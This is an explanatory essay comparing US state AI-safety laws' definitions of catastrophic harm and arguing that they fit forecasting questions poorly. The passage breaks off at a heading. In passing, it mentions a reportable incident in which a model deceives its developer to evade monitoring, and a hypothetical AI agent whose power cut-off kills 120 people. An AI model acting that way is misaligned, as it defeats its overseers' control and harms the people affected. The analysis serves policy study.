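# Why legal definitions of critical AI harm make poor forecasting questions

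## What a forecasting question needs and what a legal definition is for

A forecasting question is a question about the future that people answer with a probability and someone later settles as yes or no. Websites such as Metaculus and Polymarket publish them on elections, wars, inflation and artificial intelligence. Some of the AI questions are about catastrophes, such as whether an AI system will contribute to many deaths or an enormous financial loss before a given year. Forecasters can't put a sensible probability on that without knowing which events would count. Between 2024 and 2026 the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois passed bills that define such events with casualty figures and dollar amounts, and question writers may well prefer to copy one of those definitions rather than write their own. But legislators wrote the definitions for a different purpose, and that affects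 which disasters would settle a question as yes.

### Settling a question

Every forecasting question has resolution criteria, the written conditions under which it settles as yes or no. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, because forecasters who take part agree to be scored by them. The criteria must be complete without the background notes on the same page, which give context but normally don't affect the outcome.

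The usual test of good criteria is whether two informed strangers with the same evidence would settle the question the same way. Metaculus wants readers to be able to agree before the event as well as after it, because forecasters need to know what they are forecasting. Suppose a question asks only whether "an AI catastrophe" will happen by 2030. One forecaster takes the phrase to cover a disaster involving any model and answers 10%. Another takes it to cover only the largest companies' models and answers 2%. The two may disagree only about what the phrase means. If a small company's model then contributes to a disaster and the question resolves yes, the second forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.96 for a reasonable reading of a vague phrase. (The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so zero is perfect.) The average of the two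 forecasts, 6%, answers neither version of the question.

The resolver is the person, panel or platform that applies the criteria after the event. On Metaculus only administrators can resolve questions, though for questions of unusually high impact the site sometimes names a Resolution Council, an individual or group whose judgment decides the answer. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a 2023 list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, words many of its questions in terms of such a council's best estimate. Its compilers admitted that the boundary between questions fit for a tournament and questions too hard to resolve was "fairly arbitrary".

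Resolvers mostly work from public material, and they work fast. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had an expert forecaster resolve 100 questions by hand, which took an average of 13 minutes each with AI assistance and careful checking. The researchers had already chosen questions that were easy to resolve, so a question about a disaster would surely take longer. The expert threw out three of the 100 for missing data. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the permitted sources did not publish the required figure for the other two. The researchers put the share of questions that Metaculus has historically thrown out at about 8%.

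Criteria for questions about disasters also need two deadlines, one for the event to happen and one for the resolver to decide whether it did. An attack in November 2029 might fall well inside a 2030 deadline, while investigators take until 2032 to work out what part an AI model played. Metaculus settles some questions on a fixed date with the best information then available. It can mark a question Ambiguous if the facts are still in dispute, or annul it if the facts are clear but the criteria do not fit them, and it scores nobody in either case. Metaculus also warns in its guidance that a heavy burden of proof, or a need for a lot of research, biases a question towards no, whatever happened.

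### The job of a statutory definition

A definition in a statute helps to establish who owes a duty, and when. California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, defines "catastrophic risk" and uses the term to set out developers' obligations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest obligations fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. All frontier developers must report four kinds of event, which the law calls "critical safety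 incidents", to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

It makes sense for a legal definition to limit its coverage, because compliance costs money. The California legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to keep watch on the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also conceded that models from those smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that the state might then need another law. So the drafters knew that a disaster could fall outside their definition, and they accepted this for reasons of policy.

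The legal system can tolerate the omission because SB 53 adds to the duties under other laws and replaces none of them. Someone who kills people by using a small company's model to poison a reservoir can still be prosecuted for murder, and the victims' families can still sue. A forecasting question has nothing else to cover what its criteria leave out. If a disaster falls outside the criteria, the question resolves to "no", and the forecasters who predicted the disaster lose points.

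Courts and agencies decide doubtful cases with tools that a resolver lacks. In a lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and rules determine what happens when the evidence runs out. Under SB 53's whistleblower protections, an employee has to show that protected activity probably contributed to the company's retaliation, and the company then has to prove, to a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way regardless. New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) expressly preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that some other person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm. Such arguments can take years, and with that much time and evidence a court can work with terms like "foreseeable" and "material". An earlier California bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act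 (SB 1047)* (2024), would have had courts judge whether a developer took reasonable care by weighing four considerations, all of them "relevant but not conclusive". A volunteer resolving a forecasting question from web searches would struggle to apply that test as a judge could.

A resolver cannot rely on a court to decide whether an event met the legal definition, because a court may never take up the question. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer faces a penalty for failing to publish a required document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or departing from its own safety plan, but not for causing a disaster. A judge would have to decide whether a disaster met the statutory definition only if it came up in a dispute about one of those failures, most plausibly a missing report, and only the Attorney General can bring the case. The reports themselves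 are exempt from California's public records law. The public will get only an anonymised, aggregated annual summary, starting in 2027. New York's equivalent starts in 2028. A resolver waiting for a state to confirm that a particular event qualified could easily have the same problem as two of the discarded questions in Bosse and colleagues' sample, which relied on an approved source that does not publish the answer.

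### Why authors borrow the text anyway

Statutory wording has advantages for a question author. Anyone can read it and cite it by section number, and its casualty and damage figures look ready to use. Companies, advocates and legislators have fought over it, so the most obvious loopholes have probably been removed. It also ties a forecast to policy, because large frontier developers have to assess and describe "catastrophic risk" in the statutory sense. A forecast that uses the same definition can be compared with what those companies publish. One definition can serve for three states, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition as virtually identical to those of California and New York.

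Precision is the most doubtful advantage of a legal definition. "More than 50 people" is precise, but "materially contribute" is not, and an event must meet both conditions. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's law, she complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her complaint concerned developers' duties, not the casualty figure, but it shows that a law can go through months of negotiation and still be unclear to the governor who signs it.

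Negotiated thresholds also change. New York's casualty threshold went from 100 people to more than 50 in a little over three months, as part of an effort to match California. A question that copied the December 2025 text would have used a number the state had dropped by April. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend every year from 2027 whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered, which is much the same problem a question's resolver faces. If a question refers to "the definition in SB 53" without specifying a version, its criteria could change while people are still forecasting on it.

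### Two ways for a definition to go wrong

Whether a definition suits forecasting depends on what the forecast is for. Here, the goal is to estimate how likely AI is to cause a disaster of a certain size, whoever built the model. A harm question is about exactly this, while a statute-based question settles yes only if the event meets a definition taken from a law. For this goal, a statutory definition can count events that it should exclude, and it can miss events that it should include.

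SB 53's list of critical safety incidents shows how the first error arises. One entry covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. A question about whether a "critical safety incident" will occur in 2027 could therefore resolve yes even if nobody is hurt, and many people who saw only the headline probability would mistake it for the chance of a disaster.

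The second error would occur if a small company trained a model with 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and the model helped a terrorist group release a pathogen that killed 5,000 people. A question built on the law's definition of catastrophic risk would resolve to "no".

Write *H* for the event that the harm occurs and *S* for the event that the statutory definition is met. Then

P(*S*) = P(*H*) − P(*H* and not *S*) + P(*S* and not *H*).

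The middle term is the probability of a missed disaster, and the last term is the probability of a false alarm. An example with invented numbers shows how fast the middle term can grow. Suppose the true chance of the harm is 5%, and the statute adds four conditions unrelated to the size of the harm, each of which a disaster would meet 80% of the time. None of the four looks strict, but if they are independent, a disaster would meet all of them only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and the right answer to the statute-based question is roughly 2%. Real conditions tend to fail together (a small foreign laboratory may fall short on several at once), so with the same individual rates the loss would probably be smaller. In this example, someone who reads the 2% as the chance of an AI disaster underestimates that chance by more than half.

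Even if the two errors cancel in the total, the question can still count the wrong events. If the definition misses two percentage points of real disasters and adds two of false alarms, the total is still 5%, but two in five of the events that resolve the question as yes would not be disasters.

Legislators have good reason to worry more about a definition that is too broad than one that is too narrow, since a broad one puts costs and penalties on companies that did nothing dangerous. Someone using forecasts to prepare for disasters would usually have the opposite priority, also with good reason. A well-drafted statute can therefore make a poor set of resolution criteria.

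### The laws and where they stood in December 2026

Five texts matter here, two of them successive versions of the same New York act.

| Law | Year | Status in December 2026 | Defined term | Casualty figure | Damage figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | 2024 | Vetoed, never law | Critical harm | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million |
| RAISE Act as first signed (New York) | 2025 | Replaced in March 2026 | Critical harm | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
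| SB 53 (California) | 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | 2026 | Enacted, starts 1 January 2027 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 2026 | Enacted, starts 1 January 2027 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |

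The California legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as a stricter forerunner of SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

New York's timeline is more complicated. Hochul signed the first RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. Under its final clause, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), it was to take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law, which was 19 March 2026. Hochul did not sign the amendments, which replaced the whole article and moved the start to 1 January 2027, until 27 March. The first version may therefore have been nominally in force for about a week, although the tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the act as "in grace period" from 19 March. The start date then stayed at 1 January 2027. By November the state had opened its registration portal, and on 17 November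 the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly sent SB 315 to the governor on 26 June 2026. By October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed Illinois among the states that had enacted such a law. In November, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gave the Illinois law's start date as the beginning of 2027. The law's requirements for safety plans and independent audits do not take effect until 2028. Except for that week in March, then, SB 53 was the only one of these laws in force during 2026.

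Four features of these texts can put a disaster outside the definition however many people it kills. The first is the public-information exclusion, which leaves out harm from model output if the information was available elsewhere. SB 1047 had one, and so do SB 53 and the two laws modelled on it, but the first RAISE Act did not. The second is the set of limits on covered models and developers, which depend on computing power and, in SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, on whether the company counts as a frontier developer. These limits are especially awkward to apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can run or modify them. The third is the wording on intent and causation. The texts require some version of a material contribution by the model or its developer, and where a model acts without supervision, most require that the same conduct by a human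 would have been a crime. The fourth is territorial reach. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, whereas SB 53 has no express limit of that kind. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* discusses this difference for companies working in both states.

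## California's SB 1047 and the exclusion of publicly available information

SB 1047's definition of critical harm is hard to use in a forecasting question mainly because it excludes publicly available information, which in this bill depends on what an ordinary person could reasonably have found without the model. Otherwise, SB 1047 looks like the easiest of these texts to turn into a question. Critical harm describes something that has happened, while SB 53's term describes a risk of something happening, so an author could paste SB 1047's definition into the resolution criteria and add a deadline with little further work. Newsom vetoed the bill, but a question can still use its wording.

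### What counted as critical harm

The final text is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It lists four kinds of harm, and any of them qualifies if a "covered model" or a derivative of one "caused or materially enabled" it:

- (A) Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
- (B) Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and a model either conducted the attacks or gave precise instructions for them.
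- (C) A model acting with limited human supervision causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, through conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.
- (D) Other grave harms to public safety and security occur that are of comparable severity.

The bill then makes three exclusions. The first is for publicly available information. The second is for harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to what the software could do. The third is for harm that the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model did not cause or materially enable. Because that list includes storage, the third exclusion would probably not cover harm done with a model stolen from its developer.

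A resolver would run into difficulties before reaching any exclusion. The bill puts no number on "mass casualties", so the catch-all in (D), which requires comparable harm, has no fixed threshold. Category (A) has no damage figure, so a weapon that contaminated a city centre, killed three people and caused $50 billion in damage could qualify only through the catch-all. The bill defines critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would be debilitating "in the state", so category (B) would not cover an attack on Ohio's hospitals unless it also harmed California. The wording also changed during the bill's passage. In the summary of the June 2024 draft in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the cyberattack category has no condition about precise instructions. By August, it covered only attacks that a model conducted or gave precise instructions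 for.

The definition also depends on the size of the model. A covered model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model at great expense. A reader of the LessWrong post *My takes on SB 1047* asked why voice-cloning fraud could not add up to $500 million of critical harm. Nobody disputed that the fraud could be that large, but the answer was that a voice-cloning model would probably cost too little to be covered.

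The bill's definition of a derivative seems to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it covers a fine-tuned copy of a covered model only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A copy that a terrorist group fine-tuned for $50,000 would not count. A judge could interpret the definition less literally, or hold that the original model enabled the harm anyway, but a resolver who has promised to apply the criteria as written has less freedom.

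The bill does not define "materially enabled" either. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide favourable to the bill, predicts that judges would often look for a "but-for cause", asking whether the attacker could have done the same harm without the developer. *My takes on SB 1047*, whose writer checked the basic legal concepts with a law professor recommended by one of the bill's sponsors, applies similar reasoning to a terrorist who uses a model to make a biological weapon. If the model gives the same advice as Google, the harm doesn't count. If it halves the cost, the harm probably still doesn't count, because a determined terrorist would pay double. The harm probably does count if the model gives advice that every human expert would refuse to give, or if it cuts the cost a hundredfold, but this leaves it unclear how to treat savings between twofold and a hundredfold.

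### Why the exclusion suits liability

The public-information exclusion makes sense in a law about liability. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, a late amendment allowed California's attorney general to sue a company only once a critical harm was imminent or had occurred. The definition of critical harm therefore helped determine when a developer could be sued.

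According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the clause limits the bill to "marginal risks", the danger a model adds to what a web search already offers. Suppose a man poisons a water supply using facts that he got from a chatbot but that are also in a chemistry textbook. Making the developer pay would do little to prevent the next poisoning, because the facts would still be in the textbook. It would also give developers a reason to stop their models teaching chemistry, which would hurt students.

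OpenAI has made the same argument without a statute to support it. Two people died in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, and the widow of one of them is suing the company. The accused man, who has pleaded not guilty, had asked its chatbot, ChatGPT, about guns and about when the student union was busiest. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual responses that "could be found broadly across public sources on the internet" (quoted in CampusIDNews, *OpenAI facing lawsuits following Florida State dining hall shooting*). In the magazine Reason, Brown (2026) defended the company in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, arguing that people ask how guns work, or when a campus is crowded, for all sorts of harmless reasons. These are reasonable points about blame, but they have no bearing on how many people died or whether the chatbot made the attack easier.

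The clause is hard to apply even for its own purpose. In the comments under *My takes on SB 1047*, one reader argued that the "ordinary person" of negligence law knows that ice makes roads slippery and little else, so a developer could be liable for passing on plenty of public information. Another replied that the clause depends on what an ordinary person can access rather than what that person knows, and that smaller models already make nearly everything accessible. On that reading, a covered model would have to do something close to original intellectual work before any harm counted. A comment on *Guide to SB 1047*, another LessWrong post, suggested using what a human expert could supply as the baseline instead. That would have excluded help with writing computer viruses, since people can already write them, but still covered the design of frightening new biological ones.

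Two informed readers drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same sentence, even without an actual disaster to argue about. Good resolution criteria are supposed to prevent such disagreements.

### The same exclusion in SB 53

The legislature added a version of this exclusion to SB 53 after the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had first approved the bill. The committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists it among changes made "to address opposition concerns." The wording in AGORA's copy of the act differs from SB 1047's in almost every part.

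| Part of the clause | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What it leaves out | Harms caused or materially enabled by the information | A foreseeable and material risk from the information |
| Whose output | A covered model or its derivative | A frontier model |
| How available | "Reasonably publicly accessible" | "Publicly accessible" |
| Available to whom | "An ordinary person" | Not stated |
| In what form | Not stated | "In a substantially similar form" |
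| Alternative sources that count | Anything except a covered model or its derivative | Anything except a foundation model |

SB 53 omits SB 1047's reference to an "ordinary person", which probably widens the exclusion. A paper that only a virologist could find and follow is publicly accessible in the plain sense of the words, but under SB 1047 a lawyer could argue that it was out of an ordinary person's reach. SB 53 also requires the information to be public in a "substantially similar form", which narrows the exclusion. If forty papers each contain one step and a model writes out the whole sequence in order, it is hard to say that the sequence was already public in a similar form. SB 1047 has no such phrase, so its exclusion might cover the model's output because each step was public.

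The last row of the table matters most as AI spreads. Suppose a frontier model that both laws cover helps with an attack, and a free model trained with 10^25 operations would have given the same answers. Under SB 1047 the small model is a source "other than a covered model". If an ordinary person could reasonably have used it, the information was available elsewhere and the harm drops out of the definition. Under SB 53 the small model is still a foundation model, because that term covers any general-purpose model trained on broad data, whatever its size. It doesn't count as an alternative source, and the harm stays in unless the information was also in a book or on a website. (If the attackers had used only the small model, neither definition would cover the attack in the first place.)

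SB 1047's rule is defensible for liability, because the large developer added nothing that a free model wouldn't have supplied. In a forecasting question, the same rule has a perverse effect. As small, cheap models become able to give dangerous help, an AI-assisted attack becomes more likely, but fewer of the possible attacks can resolve the question as yes. A forecaster who became more worried about AI and biological weapons might therefore have to lower the forecast.

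Cheaper computing would make this worse. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. If the price halves, a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations costs $75 million and is not covered, so it too becomes an alternative source of information that can exclude harms caused by larger models from the definition.

SB 53's rule is better for forecasting but still has gaps. A specialised biology program trained on narrow data isn't a foundation model, so it counts as an ordinary source. It is also unclear how to treat a web page that someone generated with a chatbot and then posted. Neither law specifies when the information must have been public, which could be the day the model answered, the day of the attack or the day the resolver decides.

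### An attack that kills 200 people

In a hypothetical 2029 case, a group releases a pathogen that kills 200 people. Over the previous year, its members had put several hundred questions to a covered model, and most of the facts they used were in published papers. Two hundred deaths would presumably count as mass casualties, and the weapon falls under category (A). The resolver of a question about AI harm would have to decide whether AI made a material contribution, which is already difficult. If the question used SB 1047's definition, the resolver would also have to decide whether the exclusion for publicly available information applies.

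The resolver needs the transcripts to check the model's output against public sources, and someone then has to search for each fact. Suppose the transcripts contain forty facts that mattered, and specialists find thirty-seven of them in papers. Some of the papers are behind a paywall, one is in a language that none of the attackers could read, and the specialists took weeks to find them. Whether an ordinary person could "reasonably" have found those facts is a matter of opinion.

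Finally, the resolver must decide whether combining the facts counted as new information. The model may have told the group which of two conflicting methods to trust and why an attempt had failed. Every principle behind that explanation may be in a textbook, but no paper discusses that group's failed attempt. If the attack needed all forty facts, including the three that nobody found in print, then public information enabled it, which puts it inside the exclusion, but non-public information also enabled it, which keeps it out. A court would probably ask whether the three facts were important enough on their own, but the clause contains no rule for deciding this.

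Much of the evidence may never become public. The developer holds the transcripts, if they exist, and a group running an open-weight model on its own computers might leave none. Companies do not necessarily report suspicious conversations either. According to Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI banned users who had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons but did not alert the authorities, and no federal rule required it to. SB 1047's drafters seem to have expected trouble with attribution, since AGORA's copy of the bill requires developers to take reasonable care that critical harms can be "accurately and reliably attributed" to their models. But the bill also exempts from public records law the safety protocols and audit reports that developers would have given the attorney general.

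If investigators found that the model had supplied biological information that was unavailable elsewhere, publishing it would make it available to everyone, so they would have strong reason to redact it. The public would therefore be less likely to see the evidence in cases where the exclusion most clearly does not apply.

In the Florida State shooting, by contrast, the transcripts did come out. Florida police released logs, and a reporter read a year of the accused man's messages, more than 6,600 of them, for Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter's harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026). Publication was easier because questions about guns and lunch hours are fairly safe to print. Even so, the article came out sixteen months after the attack, and the two sides still disagree about whether ChatGPT advised the gunman or merely answered him.

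When transcripts are missing, the resolution depends on the burden of proof. The question about the biological attack resolves no if the resolver must be satisfied that the information was not public, but yes if the exclusion applies only when someone proves that it was. A question that copies only the definition omits the courts' rules on that burden.

### Measuring what a model adds

Experts could try to settle the matter by judging how much a model helps a typical attacker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure something close to that under far better conditions than any resolver will have. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks, which together modelled the procedure for building a virus from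 a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data were compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the results, and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

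Far fewer people finished than the trial's planners had expected, so it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed beforehand had predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it, more than twice the rate. A panel of experts resolving the 2029 question would rely on the same kind of intuition.

An estimate of the average effect would not settle a single case anyway. Write *R* for the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. If AI help never turns a success into a failure, then among the groups that succeed with AI, the share that would have failed without it is

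(*R* − 1) / *R*.

At *R* = 1.42 that share is about 30%, and at 2.62 it is about 62%. If *R* is 1 or less, the share is zero. If a resolver applied the trial's pooled estimate to the invented attack, purely as an illustration, they could conclude either that the model probably made the difference or that it probably didn't. The share is exactly half at *R* = 2, and the trial's results don't establish whether *R* is above or below 2.

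Hong and colleagues caution against overinterpreting their null result or using it to estimate worst-case risk. They studied mid-2025 models. They also supplied a working laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to plan a whole project or obtain materials. The trial is still evidence against the idea that those models made novices vastly more capable, since a hundredfold effect would have been obvious.

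The study's group without AI could use websites, papers and videos but no language models, which is close to SB 53's baseline of sources other than a foundation model. Testing SB 1047's baseline would have required a third group using small models that the bill didn't cover. The results also suggest a weakness in SB 1047's exclusion of publicly available information. People without AI completed every task at least occasionally, so the necessary information was public. Yet on growing cells, the task where AI seemed to help most, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. That help may have consisted entirely of better-organised public information, in which case SB 1047's clause, read literally, would disregard all of it.

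### Why a question still needs some exclusion

Deleting the clause creates the opposite error. According to NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program to help plan attack* (2025), the main suspect in the May 2025 bombing of a California fertility clinic had used an AI program to look up explosives. He died in the blast, and four other people were injured. A soldier who blew up a vehicle in Las Vegas that January had asked ChatGPT similar questions. Both men could presumably have found much of this information with a search engine. If either bomb had killed 100 people, a forecasting question based only on whether the attacker had used AI would have resolved yes.

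Chatbots are now so common that most of the events that resolve the question yes could be attacks in which AI played no important part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance by some deadline of an attack that kills 100 people without important help from AI, and that 80% of such attackers ask a chatbot about something while preparing. Those attacks alone give the question an 8% chance of resolving yes. If the chance of an attack that AI made possible is 1%, about eight in nine of the events that resolve the question are false positives.

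A strict causal test could partly replace a separate exclusion for publicly available information. If "materially enabled" means that the attack would have failed without the model, facts available in any library already fail the test, and the exclusion adds little except another search for the resolver. The exclusion matters more when the causal wording is loose, as in a question that counts any AI "involvement". The question has to screen out help that made no real difference to the attackers, and whether the facts were in print is only a rough guide to that. An exclusion based on the difference the model made would still leave out a bomber's idle search, but it would not automatically discard an attack that killed 200 people because the relevant papers were in a library.

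## New York's RAISE Act as first signed: crimes, intent and human intermediaries

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its definition of critical harm has no exclusion for public information, so applying it does not require searching the scientific literature for what a model told an attacker. The definition has other limits. If a model acts on its own, its conduct must be something that would be a crime if a person did it. If a person does the harm with a model's help, the developer must bear some responsibility for what that person did.

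### What the signed text covered

In the text that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, critical harm means the death or serious injury of "one hundred or more people", or at least $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property". A large developer's "use, storage, or release" of a frontier model must have "caused or materially enabled" the harm, which must have come about in one of two ways:

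- (a) through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or
- (b) through conduct by an AI model that acts with "no meaningful human intervention" and that, if a human did it, would be a crime in New York's penal law of a kind that depends on intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Conduct that would amount to soliciting such a crime, or to helping someone commit it, also counts.

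Under the act, a frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. So is a smaller model that a developer trained to imitate a frontier model, if that training cost more than $5 million. A large developer is anyone who has trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models. Universities doing academic research are exempt, and the act's definition of a "person" seems to leave out government agencies, so a disaster involving a national laboratory's model would probably not count.

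In some respects this definition is wider than SB 1047's. The damage figure applies to weapons too, so an attack that contaminated a city but killed only three people could qualify directly. Route (b) refers to "an artificial intelligence model", not a frontier model, so a small model could do the damage as long as a large developer's release of a frontier model materially enabled it. The deaths also don't have to come from one incident. But the drafters left training out of the list of developer's activities, so a lawyer would have to argue that a model that did harm during training was in "use" or "storage".

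A resolver would need to work from the bill itself, because published summaries differ from it in ways that could change the answer. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) may reflect an earlier draft. The law firm Alston & Bird also paraphrased the definition loosely, as did the privacy association IAPP in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*.

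| Part of the definition | Signed text | Published summary |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | "More than 100 people" (Morgan Lewis) |
| Developer's activity | Use, storage or release | Creation as well (Morgan Lewis) |
| Model's independence | "No meaningful human intervention" | "Limited human intervention" (Morgan Lewis) |
| Crime | The model's own conduct would be a crime, or would be soliciting or aiding one | The model is "autonomously committing or enabling a crime" (Alston & Bird) |
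| Human intermediary | A limit on which harms count | A further kind of harm, where a model "could help a person commit a foreseeable crime" (IAPP) |

The last row is the most serious because it turns a restriction into an extra way to qualify. Commentary is also an unreliable guide to the rest of the act. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the original as requiring annual independent audits and protecting whistleblowers. The signed text does neither, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that legislators had already removed the whistleblower protections.

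### Crimes without a criminal

Criminal liability usually depends on the defendant's state of mind as well as their actions. A person intends a result when they consciously aim to bring it about. A person is reckless if they know of a serious and unjustifiable risk and take it anyway, like a driver who races through a crowded street because he is late. Gross negligence is roughly the failure to notice a risk that any sensible person would have noticed, where the failure is bad enough to deserve punishment and not just a lawsuit. New York's penal law calls its version "criminal negligence", and it also recognises acting "knowingly", which is missing from the RAISE Act's list of mental states. A court could probably resolve both mismatches.

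Ordinary mistakes fall below all of these, so route (b) leaves out accidents. If an AI system controlling railway signals misread a faulty sensor and sent two trains onto the same track, killing 140 people, the deaths would not be critical harm, because a human signaller who made the same honest mistake would not have committed a crime. A question built on the definition would resolve no, although an AI system had caused one of the worst rail disasters in American history. The limit is reasonable in a statute with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but someone who wants to know how likely AI is to kill 100 people has no reason to exclude accidents.

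Conduct that looks deliberate is harder to classify. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent that runs a power company's network cuts off a district during a cold snap to meet a cost target, and 120 people die. The agent's log includes a line about residents who depend on home ventilators. To decide whether this would be a crime "if committed by a human", a resolver has to imagine a human in the agent's place, but the act does not specify what that human knows or wants.

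A resolver could ask whether a human could commit a crime by doing the same thing. That test would exclude almost nothing, since cutting off the power is murder if the person doing it wants the residents to die. A resolver could also look for something in the model that corresponds to intent or recklessness. The line about ventilators looks like awareness of a risk, but the text a model produces while it works may be a poor guide to why it acted, and researchers disagree about whether "awareness" is the right word. A third option is to imagine a competent human operator in the model's place, with the same information. A jury might well call that operator reckless, unless the line about ventilators was one of 50,000 lines, more than anyone could be expected to read.

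These approaches can give different answers for the same 120 deaths, though they agree in the plainest cases, such as a model that locks hospitals out of their records and demands money. Courts have long attributed criminal intent to companies, but they normally find that intent in the minds of employees, and route (b) applies only if no human was meaningfully involved. The legislature left the choice of method to judges, and no judge had to choose one.

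### When a person does the harm

Most catastrophes that people worry about involve a human attacker, and for those the act has a further clause. It presumes that a harm "inflicted by an intervening human actor" does not result from the developer's activities. To overcome the presumption, someone has to establish three conditions:

- The developer's activities were "a substantial factor in bringing about the harm".
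- The attacker's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
- The conduct could reasonably have been prevented or mitigated by a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

The wording draws on how courts think about causes. The but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened anyway, is too strict in some cases. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither is a but-for cause. Asking whether each fire was a substantial factor, meaning an important contributor, sensibly counts both. The but-for test is also far too broad, since a murderer's grandparents are a but-for cause of the murder. Courts therefore require a proximate cause, one connected closely enough to the harm that it is fair to hold somebody responsible. This depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable. A stranger's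 later act can be bizarre enough that the defendant's conduct no longer counts as a proximate cause.

The clause on human actors combines a substantial-factor test with a strict foreseeability test, under which the person's conduct must have been probable as well as foreseeable. The third condition resembles the test for defective products, where a victim may have to show that the manufacturer could have used a safer design. If thieves took a model from a developer's servers and used it in an attack, whether the attack counted under this condition would depend partly on whether the developer's security was adequate.

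Legislators had reason to include these provisions, because a law that held developers answerable for every criminal among their users would have been harder to defend. The bill's sponsor, in a statement on the New York State Senate's website, said the aim was to make the largest companies plan so that their products "aren't used to hurt people", which invites the objection that the people who hurt others are the ones responsible. Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, raised that objection for the trade association NetChoice even though the bill contained the clause, warning that it would "misplace liability on developers".

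### An attack on a city's water supply

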